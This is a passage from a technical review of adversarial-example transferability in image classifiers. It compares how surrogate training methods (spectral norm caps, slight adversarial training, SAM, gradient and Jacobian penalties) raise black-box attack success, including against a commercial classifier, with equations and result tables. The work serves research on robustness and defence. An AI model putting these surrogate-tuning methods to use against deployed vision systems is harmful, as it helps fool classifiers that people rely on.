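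The type of model is hard to rule out as an explanation. A linear classifier that separates 8s from 9s has little in common with a ResNet-101 that sorts photographs into ten classes. Weight decay also helped the small neural network, which counts somewhat against this explanation, but that network has only 50 units per layer and is much simpler than a ResNet.

Whether the surrogate and target share training data may matter more than any of these differences. Demontis and colleagues trained surrogates and targets on separate images, while Gubri and colleagues assume that the attacker has the target's training set. The linear example at the start of this section reproduces both results. With separate data, strong decay filters out chance patterns in the surrogate's training set that are absent from the target's. With the same data, the target has learned those patterns too, and the best surrogate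 weights them as the target does. Extending this explanation to deep networks is a guess, and it does not explain the ResNet-18 result.

One experiment could separate most of these explanations. It would train surrogates of the same architecture with and without batch normalization, on the target's images and on a disjoint set, and test them against targets trained with several strengths of decay. For each combination, it would vary the surrogate's decay, repeat each setting with several random seeds, and record clean accuracy. If matching explains the effect, the best surrogate decay should follow the target's. If shared data explains it, the best decay should be higher on the disjoint set. If underfitting explains it, transfer should fall only where clean accuracy does. If normalization explains it, a surrogate trained without decay but with its weight norms copied from a decayed one should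 transfer equally well. Testing the effect of model type would require a second, simpler architecture.

### Capping each layer's stretch

Weight decay penalizes every weight, but the Jacobian is limited by how far each layer can stretch its input. The spectral norm, a matrix's largest singular value, measures this directly. For the three layers that pass 100 values through unchanged, each spectral norm is 1, so their product is 1, which equals the Jacobian's spectral norm. The product of Frobenius norms was 1,000. The spectral bound is still usually loose, because the direction one layer stretches most is rarely the direction the next layer stretches most.

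*Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning* (2017) proposed penalizing large spectral norms to make networks less sensitive to perturbations. Wang and Farnia, in *On the Role of Generalization in Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2023), used a hard cap on surrogates instead:

$$\tilde{W} = \frac{W}{\max\left(1,\ \|W\|_2/\beta\right)}$$

A matrix with a spectral norm above $\beta$ shrinks until its norm equals $\beta$, and other matrices stay unchanged. In a plain chain of eight layers whose activation functions do not stretch their input, $\beta = 1$ limits the Jacobian's spectral norm to 1, and $\beta = 1.3$ limits it to 8.2. Batch normalization would undo this cap, as it undoes weight decay, unless the cap also covered the normalization's scaling.

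Wang and Farnia split each training set in half, one half for the surrogate and the other for the target. They attacked with 15-step PGD and a Euclidean budget of 5% of the average image's length. The table gives the error rate of each target on images that it classified correctly before the attack, first without the cap and then with $\beta = 1$:

| Dataset and surrogate | Target VGG-16 | Target ResNet-18 |
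|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | 10.5% → 16.2% | 8.7% → 13.9% |
| CIFAR-10, Inception | 10.4% → 15.0% | 8.4% → 13.4% |
| CIFAR-100, AlexNet | 22.9% → 32.3% | 26.0% → 35.3% |
| CIFAR-100, Inception | 30.3% → 33.0% | 27.0% → 30.1% |
| SVHN, AlexNet | 21.1% → 27.6% | 22.5% → 29.2% |
| SVHN, Inception | 19.3% → 33.9% | 17.7% → 31.3% |

The cap helped in every case, by 3 to 15 points. This fits the idea that regularization helps most when the surrogate and target are trained on different images.

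But the surrogates had all gone through adversarial training, which already smooths a network and here led to severe overfitting. Without the cap, the AlexNet surrogate's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 54.5 points lower on test images than on training images. The cap reduced this gap to 34.2 points. Stopping training early reduced the gap much further for both surrogates. It also raised an Inception surrogate's success against VGG-16 from 12.7% to 19.8%, slightly more than the cap did. The cap may therefore have helped mainly by limiting overfitting, and it might help less on a surrogate with standard training.

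Wang and Farnia also prove a bound involving spectral norms, but it limits the difference between an attack's transfer on training images and on new ones. A surrogate that gives every image the same scores would have no such difference, yet adversarial examples made on it would not transfer at all. Their experiments similarly report the gap between training and test accuracy. That gap can shrink because the surrogate fits its training images less well, so the gap alone does not show that the capped and uncapped surrogates had comparable clean accuracy.

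## How slight adversarial training and sharpness-aware minimization smooth a model

The surrogates that Wang and Farnia capped had already gone through adversarial training, which smooths a network without an explicit penalty. Each training step attacks the current network and trains it on the perturbed images instead of the clean ones. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) perturbs the weights instead, taking its gradient at nearby weights where the loss is higher. For small perturbations, both methods amount to penalizing the length of the loss gradient, with respect to the input in adversarial training and the weights in SAM.

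### Training on the worst nearby image

Adversarial training minimizes the loss at the worst image within a budget $\epsilon$ of each training image:

$$\min_w\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L_w(x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The inner maximization is an attack on the current network, usually a few steps of PGD. The outer minimization is an ordinary weight update on the images that the attack returns. The trainer treats $\delta$ as a constant when differentiating with respect to the weights. At an exact maximum this gives the right derivative, because a small allowed change in $\delta$ would not raise the loss to first order. Adversarial training therefore needs only ordinary backpropagation, with an extra pass for each PGD step.

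Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, showed that adversarial training with a very small budget produces much better surrogates for targeted attacks. They used ResNet50 networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet with Euclidean budgets from 0 to 5, and called those with budgets of roughly 0.03 to 1 slightly robust. Their robust target networks were trained with a budget of 3. A budget of 0.1, spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 colour image, moves each value by only 0.07 of one step on the 255-step scale. The transfer attack may move each value by up to 16 steps, which allows a Euclidean length of up to 24.

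Zhang and colleagues trained with perturbation budgets from 0.01 to 1 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.05 to 5 on ImageNette. Their inner attack used ten steps on CIFAR-10 and five on ImageNette.

### A small budget acts as a gradient penalty

Finlay and Oberman's argument for the unsquared penalty applies directly to the inner maximization. Within a small budget, the worst perturbation raises the loss by about $\epsilon$ times the dual norm of the input gradient $g$:

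$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(x+\delta, y) \approx L(x,y) + \epsilon\,\|g\|_*$$

Adversarial training with a small Euclidean budget $\epsilon$ thus resembles an unsquared input-gradient penalty of strength $\lambda = \epsilon$. In the two-pixel classifier, where $g$ has length 1.118, the true rise in loss exceeds this approximation by about 1% at a budget of 0.01, 13% at 0.1 and 69% at 0.5.

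The correspondence also lets us compare the strengths of input-gradient penalties and adversarial training. If both use the same pixel units, even the weakest input-gradient penalty that Zhang and colleagues used on CIFAR-10 corresponds to an adversarial budget ten times the smallest budget they used.

### Where the resemblance ends

The next term in the expansion brings in curvature. With $\hat g$ for the unit vector along the gradient and $H$ for the input Hessian, the worst-case loss within a Euclidean budget is

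$$L(x,y) + \epsilon\|g\| + \tfrac{1}{2}\epsilon^2\, \hat g^\top H \hat g + \dots$$

Adversarial training therefore penalizes curvature along the gradient directly, whereas the gradient penalty lowers it only as a side effect.

Zhang and colleagues derive the effect on curvature differently. They assume that each training image is a local minimum of the loss, so the gradient term is zero, which leaves only a curvature penalty of $\tfrac{1}{2}\epsilon^2\|H\|$. This assumption is not always true. In a logistic model with a margin of 5 and weights of length 2, for example, the gradient term at $\epsilon = 0.1$ is ten times the curvature term.

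Deep networks may be closer to their assumption. The standard CIFAR-100 network that Srinivas and colleagues measured had a normalized curvature of 271, so its curvature term could be as large as 1.4 times its gradient term at a budget of 0.01, and nearly 14 times at 0.1. These are upper limits, because the gradient need not point in the direction of greatest curvature. The gradient-penalty approximation might fail even at slight budgets, but it should improve as training makes the network smoother.

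A finite budget also narrows the confidence loophole. In a logistic model, the attack lowers the margin $m$ by exactly $\epsilon\|w\|$, so adversarial training minimizes

$$\log\left(1 + e^{-(m - \epsilon\|w\|)}\right)$$

In a steep model with $\|w\| = 30$, an image with a margin of 2 is 0.067 from the decision boundary. With $\lambda = 0.1$, doubling all the weights cuts the loss plus gradient penalty from 0.48 to 0.13. But an attack with a budget of 0.1 crosses the boundary, so doubling the weights raises the worst-case loss from 1.31 to 2.13. For images farther from the boundary than the budget, doubling the weights still lowers the worst-case loss. In the network that Srinivas and colleagues attacked, however, perturbations of length 0.1 halved the accuracy, so many of the images were within that distance of the boundary.

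### What a little robustness does for transfer

Springer and colleagues attacked 1,000 ImageNet images, each from a different class and each with a random wrong class as its goal. They used 300 steps and a limit of 16/255. Their attack added momentum, random resizing and blurring of the gradient to the basic method, and it raised the logit of the chosen class instead of lowering the cross-entropy loss. These are the shares of images that each target put in the chosen class:

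| Target | Surrogate budget 0 | Budget 0.1 | Budget 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 40.0% | 78.8% | 62.4% |
| ResNet50V2 | 15.3% | 64.5% | 59.5% |
| DenseNet121 | 77.9% | 84.0% | 67.0% |
| Average of eight convolutional networks | 43.2% | 72.6% | 57.4% |
| ViT (a vision transformer) | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
| CLIP (trained to match images with captions) | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

Attacks on convolutional targets succeeded most often when the surrogate's budget was about 0.1. Against the two transformers, a surrogate with a budget of 1 worked at least as well as one with 0.1, and against CLIP it worked much better. Springer and colleagues found the same pattern on CIFAR-10, with smaller gains.

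The best budget also depends on the attack. When the attack used cross-entropy instead of the logit loss, the average for the eight convolutional networks was 12.8% with the standard surrogate, 53.5% at a budget of 0.1 and 61.2% at a budget of 1. One possible reason is that the cross-entropy gradient shrinks once the surrogate is confident in the chosen class. A smoother surrogate takes longer to become confident, so its gradient would remain useful for more of the 300 steps.

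Springer and colleagues attribute the gains to shared features. On their account, a standard network relies on many patterns that tiny perturbations can alter, and these patterns differ between networks. Slight adversarial training removes the most fragile patterns and leaves those that most networks use. A large perturbation budget removes too many, including some that the target models rely on.

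To test this, they perturbed one image until the surrogate's last hidden layer responded to it much as it did to another image, and then measured how closely the target's responses to the two images matched. For VGG16, the average cosine similarity between its responses was 0.33 with the standard surrogate, 0.53 with a surrogate adversarially trained at a budget of 0.1, and 0.33 again at a training budget of 5. This fits the explanation but is not independent evidence for it, because the test is itself a transfer attack, with a perturbation budget of 16/255. A smoother surrogate could raise the cosine similarity even if the two networks shared no more features than before.

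Gubri and colleagues cast doubt on a related argument, that early stopping helps because networks learn robust features first and fragile ones later. They trained one surrogate on a version of CIFAR-10 altered to contain mostly robust features and another on a version with mostly fragile ones. Both transferred best partway through training and worse by the end. If the order of learning explained why early stopping helps, the surrogate trained on fragile features should have kept improving. This result concerns early stopping, so it doesn't rule out the explanation for slight adversarial training.

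### The cost of shifting the data

Zhang and colleagues also found that transfer rises with the training budget and then falls, and that the best training budget depends on the dataset and the attack budget. In their tests on a commercial image classifier from Alibaba, untargeted attacks with a budget of 8/255 succeeded 18.6% of the time with the standard ImageNette surrogate, 35.0% with a surrogate trained at a budget of 1 and 15.6% with one trained at a budget of 5. At 16/255, the rates were 52.2%, 82.6% and 60.0%, so the most robust surrogate outperformed the standard one only at the larger attack budget.

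They attribute the rise and fall to a trade-off. Small budgets remove most of the curvature and reduce alignment only slightly. Larger budgets remove little additional curvature but continue to reduce alignment.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that alignment falls because adversarial training changes the data distribution. Natural images occupy a thin region of the space of all possible images, and a perturbation can push an image out of it. A larger perturbation budget allows more images unlike any in the target's training set. A surrogate fitted to such images learns a different function, so its gradients should point in different directions from those of a target trained on clean data. In slides on the same work, Zhang and colleagues concede that they cannot explain the loss of alignment theoretically. They also do not measure how many training perturbations push images out of the natural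 region.

They test the hypothesis indirectly, with four common ways of altering training data. Cutout blanks out part of an image. CutMix replaces part of an image with a piece of another, and Mixup blends two whole images. Both also mix the labels. Label smoothing leaves the image unchanged and gives some of the label's probability to the wrong classes. The table shows the average cosine similarity between the gradients of ResNet18 surrogates and VGG16 targets on CIFAR-10, with an adversarial budget of 0.01.

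| Alteration | Altered surrogate, standard target | Standard surrogate, altered target | Both altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.141 | 0.141 | – |
| Cutout | 0.103 | 0.135 | 0.140 |
| CutMix | 0.036 | 0.056 | 0.064 |
| Mixup | 0.035 | 0.038 | 0.160 |
| Label smoothing | 0.047 | 0.014 | 0.022 |
| Adversarial training | 0.139 | 0.131 | 0.178 |

All four alterations lower alignment with a standard target, and the three that change labels lower it most. Underfitting cannot be the general reason, because the strongest Mixup surrogate was more accurate on clean images than the standard one (96.1% against 94.4%). For each altered target, training the surrogate in the same way gives a higher cosine similarity than standard training. The hypothesis predicts this gain, but it is substantial only for Mixup and adversarial training.

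Label smoothing is weaker evidence than it looks because it pushes the wrong classes' probabilities towards equality, which can change the direction of the input gradient even if the network has learned the same features.

The hypothesis also has less to say about very small budgets. With $\delta = \epsilon \hat g$, the weight update on the perturbed image is approximately

$$\nabla_w L(x+\delta, y) \approx \nabla_w L(x,y) + \epsilon\,\nabla_w \|g\|$$

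The right-hand side is the update for an input-gradient penalty on the clean image. Zhang and colleagues class this penalty as a method that leaves the data distribution unchanged. But as long as the approximation holds, the penalty and adversarial training train the network in the same way, so any loss of alignment from one should also appear with the other. A shift in the data can make their effects differ only when the perturbation budget is large enough for the approximation to fail.

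### SAM perturbs the weights

Adversarial training may flatten a network in weight space as well. Gubri and colleagues cite earlier work that found adversarially trained networks flatter than standard ones, and they suggest that slight adversarial training improves surrogates partly for this reason. SAM pursues flatness directly. Each training step has two parts:

$$u_t = \rho\,\frac{\nabla_w L(w_t)}{\|\nabla_w L(w_t)\|}, \qquad w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\left(\nabla_w L(w_t + u_t) + \lambda w_t\right)$$

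Sharpness-aware minimization moves the weights a fixed distance $\rho$ in the direction that increases the loss and computes the gradient there. It then returns to the original weights and updates them using that gradient and the usual weight decay. The first move is a one-step attack on the weights, and the procedure approximately minimizes the highest loss within a distance $\rho$ of them.

The first-order calculation is the same as for images, with weights in place of pixels:

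$$\max_{\|u\| \le \rho} L(w+u) \approx L(w) + \rho\,\|\nabla_w L(w)\|$$

SAM resembles a penalty on the norm of the weight gradient. Explicit gradient regularization, a close relative, adds the square of this norm to the loss and differentiates it by double backpropagation. SAM gets the penalty's effect without differentiating a gradient, because the gradient at the shifted weights already differs from the gradient at the original weights by about $\rho$ times the derivative of the norm.

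Gubri and colleagues obtained their best surrogates by training with SAM at an unusually large $\rho$. These surrogates generalized to clean images about as well as ordinary ones, so better accuracy does not explain the improvement. SAM beat early stopping by up to 28.8 percentage points. During ordinary training, the sharpness of the loss in weight space dropped at each cut in the learning rate, when transfer peaked. This is only a correlation, since the cut changes much else about training, but the gains from SAM are evidence that flatness itself improves transfer.

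### How pressure on the weights can reach the input

An attack follows the input gradient, so flatness in weight space can affect it only if the two are linked. One linear layer is enough to show a link. Let the layer compute $z = Wx$, and let $a$ be the derivative of the loss with respect to $z$. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_W \ell = a\,x^\top, \qquad \nabla_x \ell = W^\top a$$

The weight gradient has Frobenius norm $\|a\|\,\|x\|$, and the input gradient is no longer than $\|W\|\,\|a\|$, where $\|W\|$ is the spectral norm. Eliminating $\|a\|$ gives

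$$\|\nabla_x \ell\| \le \frac{\|W\|\,\|\nabla_W \ell\|}{\|x\|}$$

The two sides of the bound are equal for a single output, such as the two-pixel classifier's logit difference. The bound also applies to the first layer of a deep network if that layer is fully connected, whatever comes after it. If $\|W\|$ stays fixed, reducing the weight gradient therefore lowers the bound on the input gradient.

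Zhang and colleagues cite the general proof for deep networks from *Why Neural Networks Find Simple Solutions* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2022). The proof concerns the derivatives of the network's outputs rather than of its loss.

The single-layer bound suggests that Zhang and colleagues found the effect weak in their own surrogates partly because $\|W\|$ can grow while the weight gradient shrinks. In a layer followed by batch normalization, doubling the weights halves their gradient and leaves the network's function unchanged, so SAM's penalty falls but the input gradient stays the same. Weight decay counteracts this growth.

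Convolution weakens the link further, because it uses the same weights at many positions and adds up the gradients from those positions. Suppose one weight $w$ multiplies two pixels that both equal 1, and the loss has derivatives of 1 and −1 with respect to the two results. The two contributions to the weight gradient cancel, while the input gradient is $(w, -w)$. Gradients can also cancel across images, because SAM normally uses the gradient of the batch's average loss. That gradient can be small even when the gradients for individual images are large.

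### What each method costs per step

Counting matrix products gives a rough measure of the computation each method needs. Standard training takes three per layer, one in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, for the derivatives with respect to the layer's input and its weights. Double backpropagation takes six per layer, because it computes one product going forward and one going back to the pixels, and differentiating each of these takes two more. A Jacobian penalty with one random direction also takes six.

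An adversarial training step with $k$ attack steps needs $2k + 3$ products, because the attack does not use the weights' derivatives. SAM needs six, since it runs the full forward and backward pass twice. The measured times below are also relative to standard training:

| Training method | Products per layer | Relative computation | Relative measured time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with or without weight decay | 3 | 1 | 1 |
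| Input-gradient penalty | 6 | 2 | 1.6 to 2.5 |
| Jacobian penalty, one random direction | 6 | 2 | 1.3 to 2 |
| Exact Jacobian penalty, ten classes | 33 | 11 | – |
| Adversarial training, one step | 5 | 1.7 | nearly 3 |
| Adversarial training, seven steps | 17 | 5.7 | 5.1 to 5.8 |
| Adversarial training, ten steps | 23 | 7.7 | – |
| SAM | 6 | 2 | – |

Finlay and Oberman timed the input-gradient penalty and seven-step adversarial training, Hoffman and colleagues timed the Jacobian penalty, and Ross and Doshi-Velez timed one-step adversarial training. They used different networks and hardware, so small differences between rows mean little. The count also excludes the extra memory that double backpropagation needs.

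The ten-step adversarial training that Zhang and colleagues used on CIFAR-10 needs nearly four times as much computation as either gradient penalty or SAM. Much of that computation may be unnecessary when the budget is small, because if the loss is almost linear within the budget, a single step along the gradient comes close to the worst image. An attacker can also skip the training by downloading networks that others have already trained, as Springer and colleagues did on ImageNet.

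## Whether the penalties align surrogate and target gradients

A smoothing term can make the surrogate's gradient smoother without aligning it with the target's. An experimenter can check the alignment because they have both models' gradients, but an attacker lacks the target's. Zhang and colleagues measured alignment for the input-gradient and Jacobian penalties, as well as for slight adversarial training and SAM. The findings below on how the penalties affect alignment come only from their study.

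### Surrogates, targets and strengths

The CIFAR-10 surrogates were ResNet18 networks trained from scratch for 200 epochs. For ImageNette, the surrogates were ResNet50 networks pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned for 50 epochs. Each dataset had four convolutional targets with different architectures. By default, the targets were trained in the standard way on the same data as the surrogates, so the results may not carry over to an attacker who has to collect separate images.

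Every setting used three random seeds. For each penalty and for SAM, Zhang and colleagues tried five strengths, low enough to keep clean accuracy above 90%. They also included explicit gradient regularization, the relative of SAM that penalizes the squared weight gradient. These are the CIFAR-10 settings:

| Method | Strengths tried | Strength in the main comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Input-gradient penalty, λ | 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 1 | 0.5 |
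| Jacobian penalty, λ | 0.00001, 0.0001, 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 | 0.0001 |
| Explicit gradient regularization, λ | 0.001, 0.005, 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 | 0.05 |
| SAM, ρ | 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.15, 0.2 | 0.1 |

Even with the 90% floor, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 ranged from 90.12% to 95.38% across these strengths, so the least accurate surrogate made more than twice as many errors as the most accurate one.

They did not vary weight decay. The best evidence for its effect on alignment is still Demontis and colleagues' comparison of small models, in which strongly regularized surrogates were better aligned on average.

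### Curvature falls most under the input penalties

Nearly all the regularized surrogates had lower input curvature than the standard ones, and stronger regularization generally lowered it further. The two input penalties lowered it much more than SAM or explicit gradient regularization did, especially on CIFAR-10, and their results varied little between seeds.

This ranking is uncertain for two reasons. Zhang and colleagues estimated curvature on training images, where the penalties act, but an attack starts from test images, where curvature may be higher. They also used raw curvature, which can fall just because a model is more confident.

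Low raw curvature isn't sufficient for transfer. Label smoothing lowered curvature on both datasets, and stronger smoothing lowered it more. But in the main PGD tests, surrogates trained with label smoothing transferred worse than standard ones at every budget and against every target. Their gradients were also much less aligned with the targets' gradients.

### Alignment with a standard target

None of these methods is designed to align the surrogate's gradients with the target's. Zhang and colleagues explain in their slides that they knew what lowers alignment but not what raises it, so they promoted smoothness and left the training data unchanged.

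The table gives the average cosine between ResNet18 surrogates and a standard VGG16 target on CIFAR-10. The last column uses the first-order formula, in which the rise in the target's loss is proportional to the cosine for a fixed Euclidean budget:

| Surrogate | Cosine | Change | First-order change in loss gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.141 | – | – |
| Input-gradient penalty | 0.139 | −0.002 | −1% |
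| Slight adversarial training, budget 0.01 | 0.139 | −0.002 | −1% |
| Explicit gradient regularization | 0.153 | +0.012 | +9% |
| Jacobian penalty | 0.185 | +0.044 | +31% |
| SAM | 0.196 | +0.055 | +39% |
| SAM with input-gradient penalty | 0.153 | +0.012 | +9% |
| SAM with Jacobian penalty | 0.219 | +0.078 | +55% |

The Jacobian penalty turns the surrogate's gradient towards the target's, but the input-gradient penalty does not. Under the Jacobian penalty, the angle between the two gradients falls only slightly, from about 81.9 to 79.3 degrees, but the cosine changes quickly near a right angle. The cosines are reported without error bars, so a change of −0.002 is best read as no change.

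The input-gradient penalty nonetheless raises untargeted attack success against a standard VGG16 by more than 20 points at 8/255. A straighter attack path is the obvious candidate explanation, since it fits the drop in curvature and better alignment at the clean image can't be the reason. But nobody measured the cosine similarity between surrogate and target gradients further along the path, where a surrogate with lower curvature might also be better aligned.

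It is an open question why the two penalties differ. The input-gradient penalty may have been stronger and pulled the surrogate further from an ordinary network, since at the settings in the table it lowered clean accuracy by 1.6 points and the Jacobian penalty did not lower it at all. Zhang and colleagues give these cosines for only one strength of each penalty, so a weaker input-gradient penalty might do better.

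Zhang and colleagues offer an explanation for SAM that they call speculative. They cite a proof by Möllenhoff and Khan that relates SAM to Bayesian learning, which averages over many plausible models instead of picking one. A SAM surrogate might then behave a little like an ensemble, with a gradient closer to what different models have in common. This interpretation doesn't explain the Jacobian penalty.

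### Targets with other training

Because an attacker may not know how the target was trained, Zhang and colleagues repeated the measurements on VGG16 targets trained with Cutout, CutMix, Mixup, label smoothing or slight adversarial training. The Jacobian penalty and SAM improved alignment with all five. The input-gradient penalty slightly reduced alignment for Cutout (−0.014) and CutMix (−0.020) and slightly increased it for Mixup and label smoothing.

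The penalty changed the cosine almost exactly as much as slight adversarial training did, with a difference of at most 0.009 for each of the six kinds of target, including the standard one. The first-order argument predicts this similarity only when the penalty's strength equals the adversarial budget. Here the strength was 0.5 and the budget 0.01, so the match may be partly luck.

Both penalties gained most against the slightly robust target, for which Zhang and colleagues also report transfer success rates. They don't state the perturbation budget for these rates, though the standard surrogate's rates against the augmented targets are close to its rate at 8/255 against a standard VGG16.

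| Surrogate | Cosine with slightly robust target | Untargeted success |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.131 | 51.3% |
| Explicit gradient regularization | 0.162 | 77.1% |
| Input-gradient penalty | 0.174 | 91.2% |
| Slight adversarial training | 0.178 | 77.0% |
| SAM | 0.189 | 79.3% |
| Jacobian penalty | 0.203 | 83.5% |
| SAM with Jacobian penalty | 0.224 | 89.2% |

The surrogates rank in nearly the same order by gradient cosine as by attack success, except for the one trained with the input-gradient penalty. That penalty raised the cosine by 0.043, less than the Jacobian penalty's 0.072, but attacks from the input-gradient surrogate succeeded almost eight points more often than attacks from the Jacobian surrogate. They also succeeded more often than attacks from the surrogate with the highest cosine in the table.

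The augmented targets give starker examples. A Mixup surrogate has a cosine of 0.160 with a Mixup target, about four times the standard surrogate's 0.038. It succeeded against such a target only 54.4% of the time, while the standard surrogate managed 69.3%. SAM with the Jacobian penalty reached 94.5% with a cosine of just 0.073. (The cosines and success rates may come from different strengths of Mixup.)

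Training the target with label smoothing cuts the cosine between the standard surrogate's gradient and the target's to 0.014, a tenth of its value with a standard target. Yet the standard surrogate still fooled the label-smoothed target 72.3% of the time. The length of the target's gradient, which also enters the first-order formula, could explain part of this. But the gradients evidently change along the path, because if they stayed the same, a surrogate whose gradient is almost perpendicular to the target's at the clean image should barely work.

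Training the surrogate the same way as the target can help when the target is more robust. Against a VGG16 trained with an adversarial budget of 0.05, attacks from a surrogate trained the same way succeeded 69.6% of the time, compared with 22.5% for the standard surrogate and 47.1% for SAM with the Jacobian penalty. Zhang and colleagues still report that SAM with one of the two penalties was the best surrogate for every kind of target, so against this one it must have been SAM with the input-gradient penalty.

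### Correlations across all the surrogates

Zhang and colleagues also correlated alignment and smoothness with untargeted transfer success across their surrogates, separately for each target and budget. A correlation of 1 means that the points lie on a rising straight line:

| Dataset and target | Alignment, 4/255 | Alignment, 16/255 | Smoothness, 4/255 | Smoothness, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
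| CIFAR-10, ResNet50 | 0.912 | 0.759 | 0.540 | 0.753 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 0.924 | 0.816 | 0.614 | 0.774 |
| CIFAR-10, InceptionV3 | 0.864 | 0.653 | 0.478 | 0.732 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet121 | 0.875 | 0.585 | 0.418 | 0.701 |
| ImageNette, VGG16 | 0.864 | 0.764 | 0.410 | 0.516 |
| ImageNette, DenseNet121 | 0.859 | 0.853 | 0.458 | 0.492 |
| ImageNette, MobileNetV2 | 0.789 | 0.780 | 0.495 | 0.625 |
| ImageNette, Xception | 0.753 | 0.721 | 0.499 | 0.624 |

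On CIFAR-10, as the theory suggests, alignment matters most for small perturbations, and smoothness catches up as the perturbation budget grows. On ImageNette, alignment stays well ahead of smoothness even at 16/255, and its correlation hardly falls for two of the four targets.

Alignment and smoothness together predict transfer success well. For the ResNet50 target at 4/255, alignment alone accounts for 83% of the variance in success (the square of 0.912), and a regression on both factors accounts for 91%. At 16/255 the figures are 58% and 88%, so smoothness adds much more there. Clean accuracy and the attack's success on the surrogate had correlations with transfer success between −0.26 and 0.29, but Zhang and colleagues deliberately kept accuracy high and used a strong attack, which limits how much these two could matter.

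These coefficients contain one more number. For a regression on two factors with correlations $r_a$ and $r_s$ to the outcome, the share of variance explained is

$$R^2 = \frac{r_a^2 + r_s^2 - 2\,r_a r_s r_{as}}{1 - r_{as}^2}$$

where $r_{as}$ is the correlation between the factors themselves. Solving for $r_{as}$ gives about 0.30 for the ResNet50 target, at all three budgets. For the other seven targets it lies between roughly 0.1 and 0.4. Smoother surrogates in this collection were therefore slightly *better* aligned. The trade-off between smoothness and alignment that Zhang and colleagues found when they raised the adversarial training budget is not a general rule, and the Jacobian penalty is a clear exception to it.

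I would not read the high correlations for alignment as a guide to choosing between penalties, though.

The collection includes surrogates trained with data augmentation, which have poor alignment and poor transfer and so widen the range of both measures. For the seven CIFAR-10 surrogates in the main comparison trained with neither augmentation nor adversarial training, the published figures give a correlation between alignment and success against the VGG16 target of 0.86 at 4/255 and 0.52 at 8/255, compared with 0.92 and 0.88 for the whole collection. Seven points are few, and a narrower range of cosines weakens any correlation, but an attacker would be choosing between these seven surrogates.

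The comparison also puts smoothness at a disadvantage. The cosine ignores the gradient's length, while raw curvature mixes how straight the loss surface is with how confident the model is, and a noisier measure usually correlates less. Normalized curvature might have correlated more strongly. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025), which tunes training settings to defend against transfer attacks, still adopts Zhang and colleagues' raw definition.

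### Setting the angle directly

*Reducing Adversarial Example Transferability Using Gradient Regularization* comes closer than correlations can to isolating the effect of alignment, because it trains pairs of networks jointly and penalizes the angle between their gradients. The pairs were small convolutional networks for MNIST digits, and the training kept the two networks' gradient lengths similar so that only the angle would differ. The study uses the gradient of the true class's probability, which points opposite to the loss gradient in both networks, so the cosine between the two networks' gradients is the same with either.

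The table shows transfer in each direction for two attacks. The first takes repeated steps using the sign of the gradient. The second, by Carlini and Wagner, searches for the smallest change that makes the network misclassify the input with high confidence.

| Training goal for the pair | Cosine on test images | Transfer, sign steps | Transfer, Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perpendicular gradients | 0.00 | 11.7%, 13.3% | 2.3%, 2.2% |
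| No constraint | 0.21 | 26.8%, 31.1% | 4.4%, 4.8% |
| Opposite gradients | −0.91 | 43.5%, 48.7% | 45.6%, 49.3% |
| Parallel gradients | – | 72.0%, 74.1% | 69.6%, 68.7% |

Making the gradients perpendicular cut transfer by about 56% for the sign steps and 47% for the Carlini–Wagner attack, and making them parallel more than doubled it for both. This is good evidence that alignment causes transfer. Clean accuracy fell by about 0.1 to 0.3 points for the perpendicular pairs, so surrogates with similar accuracy can differ greatly in alignment.

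Surprisingly, transfer between networks with opposite gradients rose well above the unconstrained level. To first order, an attack on one network in such a pair should make the other more confident in the right answer. The study suggests that the gradients were not perfectly opposite, or that the attack passed over a peak in the other network's confidence and down the far side. The first can't explain the increase, because a cosine of −0.91 should still be far worse for the attacker than 0.21. The second is plausible, since the sign attack had a budget of 1.0, the full pixel range.

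In the table, transfer rises with the absolute value of the cosine between the surrogate and target gradients. Two networks with opposite gradients are still sensitive along the same line, so a large enough perturbation along it may change both predictions. The sign should matter more at ordinary perturbation budgets, which the study didn't test.

A separate experiment varied the length of the gradient. Each pair started from the same random weights, and one network always had a gradient norm of 0.1:

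| Gradient norm of the steeper network | Transfer from the 0.1 network | Transfer to the 0.1 network |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 82.4% | 82.3% |
| 1 | 83.4% | 56.0% |
| 3 | 78.3% | 27.8% |
| 5 | 75.7% | 17.6% |
| 7 | 76.8% | 14.3% |

Ross and Doshi-Velez saw the same asymmetry with their penalized networks. The study attributes it at least partly to the difference in gradient length, but the target's gradient length can't be the whole reason, because transfer to the same shallow targets in the last column fell from 82.3% to 14.3% as the surrogate got steeper. Sign steps ignore the length of the surrogate's gradient, so the shallower surrogates' advantage on these digits likely came from the gradient's direction, at the clean image or along the path, but the study did not examine the cosine for these pairs. The shared starting weights probably made the networks more alike than an attacker's surrogate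 and a hidden target would be.

### What the cosine leaves out

The first-order gains of 31% and 39% assume a Euclidean budget, but Zhang and colleagues' attacks limit the change per pixel and follow only the signs of the gradient. For a single sign step, the share of the largest possible loss increase that the attack achieves is

$$\frac{\sum_i \mathrm{sign}(g_{S,i})\, g_{T,i}}{\sum_i |g_{T,i}|}$$

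where $i$ runs over the pixels. This can rank surrogates differently from the cosine. Let the target's gradient be (3, 1, 1, 1). A surrogate with gradient (3, −0.1, −0.1, −0.1) has a cosine of 0.84, but its sign step achieves nothing, because three small errors cancel the one large success. A surrogate with gradient (0.3, 1, 1, 1) has a cosine of only 0.64, and its sign step is perfect.

Smoothing could make this discrepancy worse. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds that robust classifiers have gradients much more concentrated around zero than ordinary ones. It criticizes taking a cosine over the full gradient because this treats every pixel as active, but pixels with tiny derivatives contribute little to the cosine. They are a problem for an attacker because a sign step moves them as far as the other pixels.

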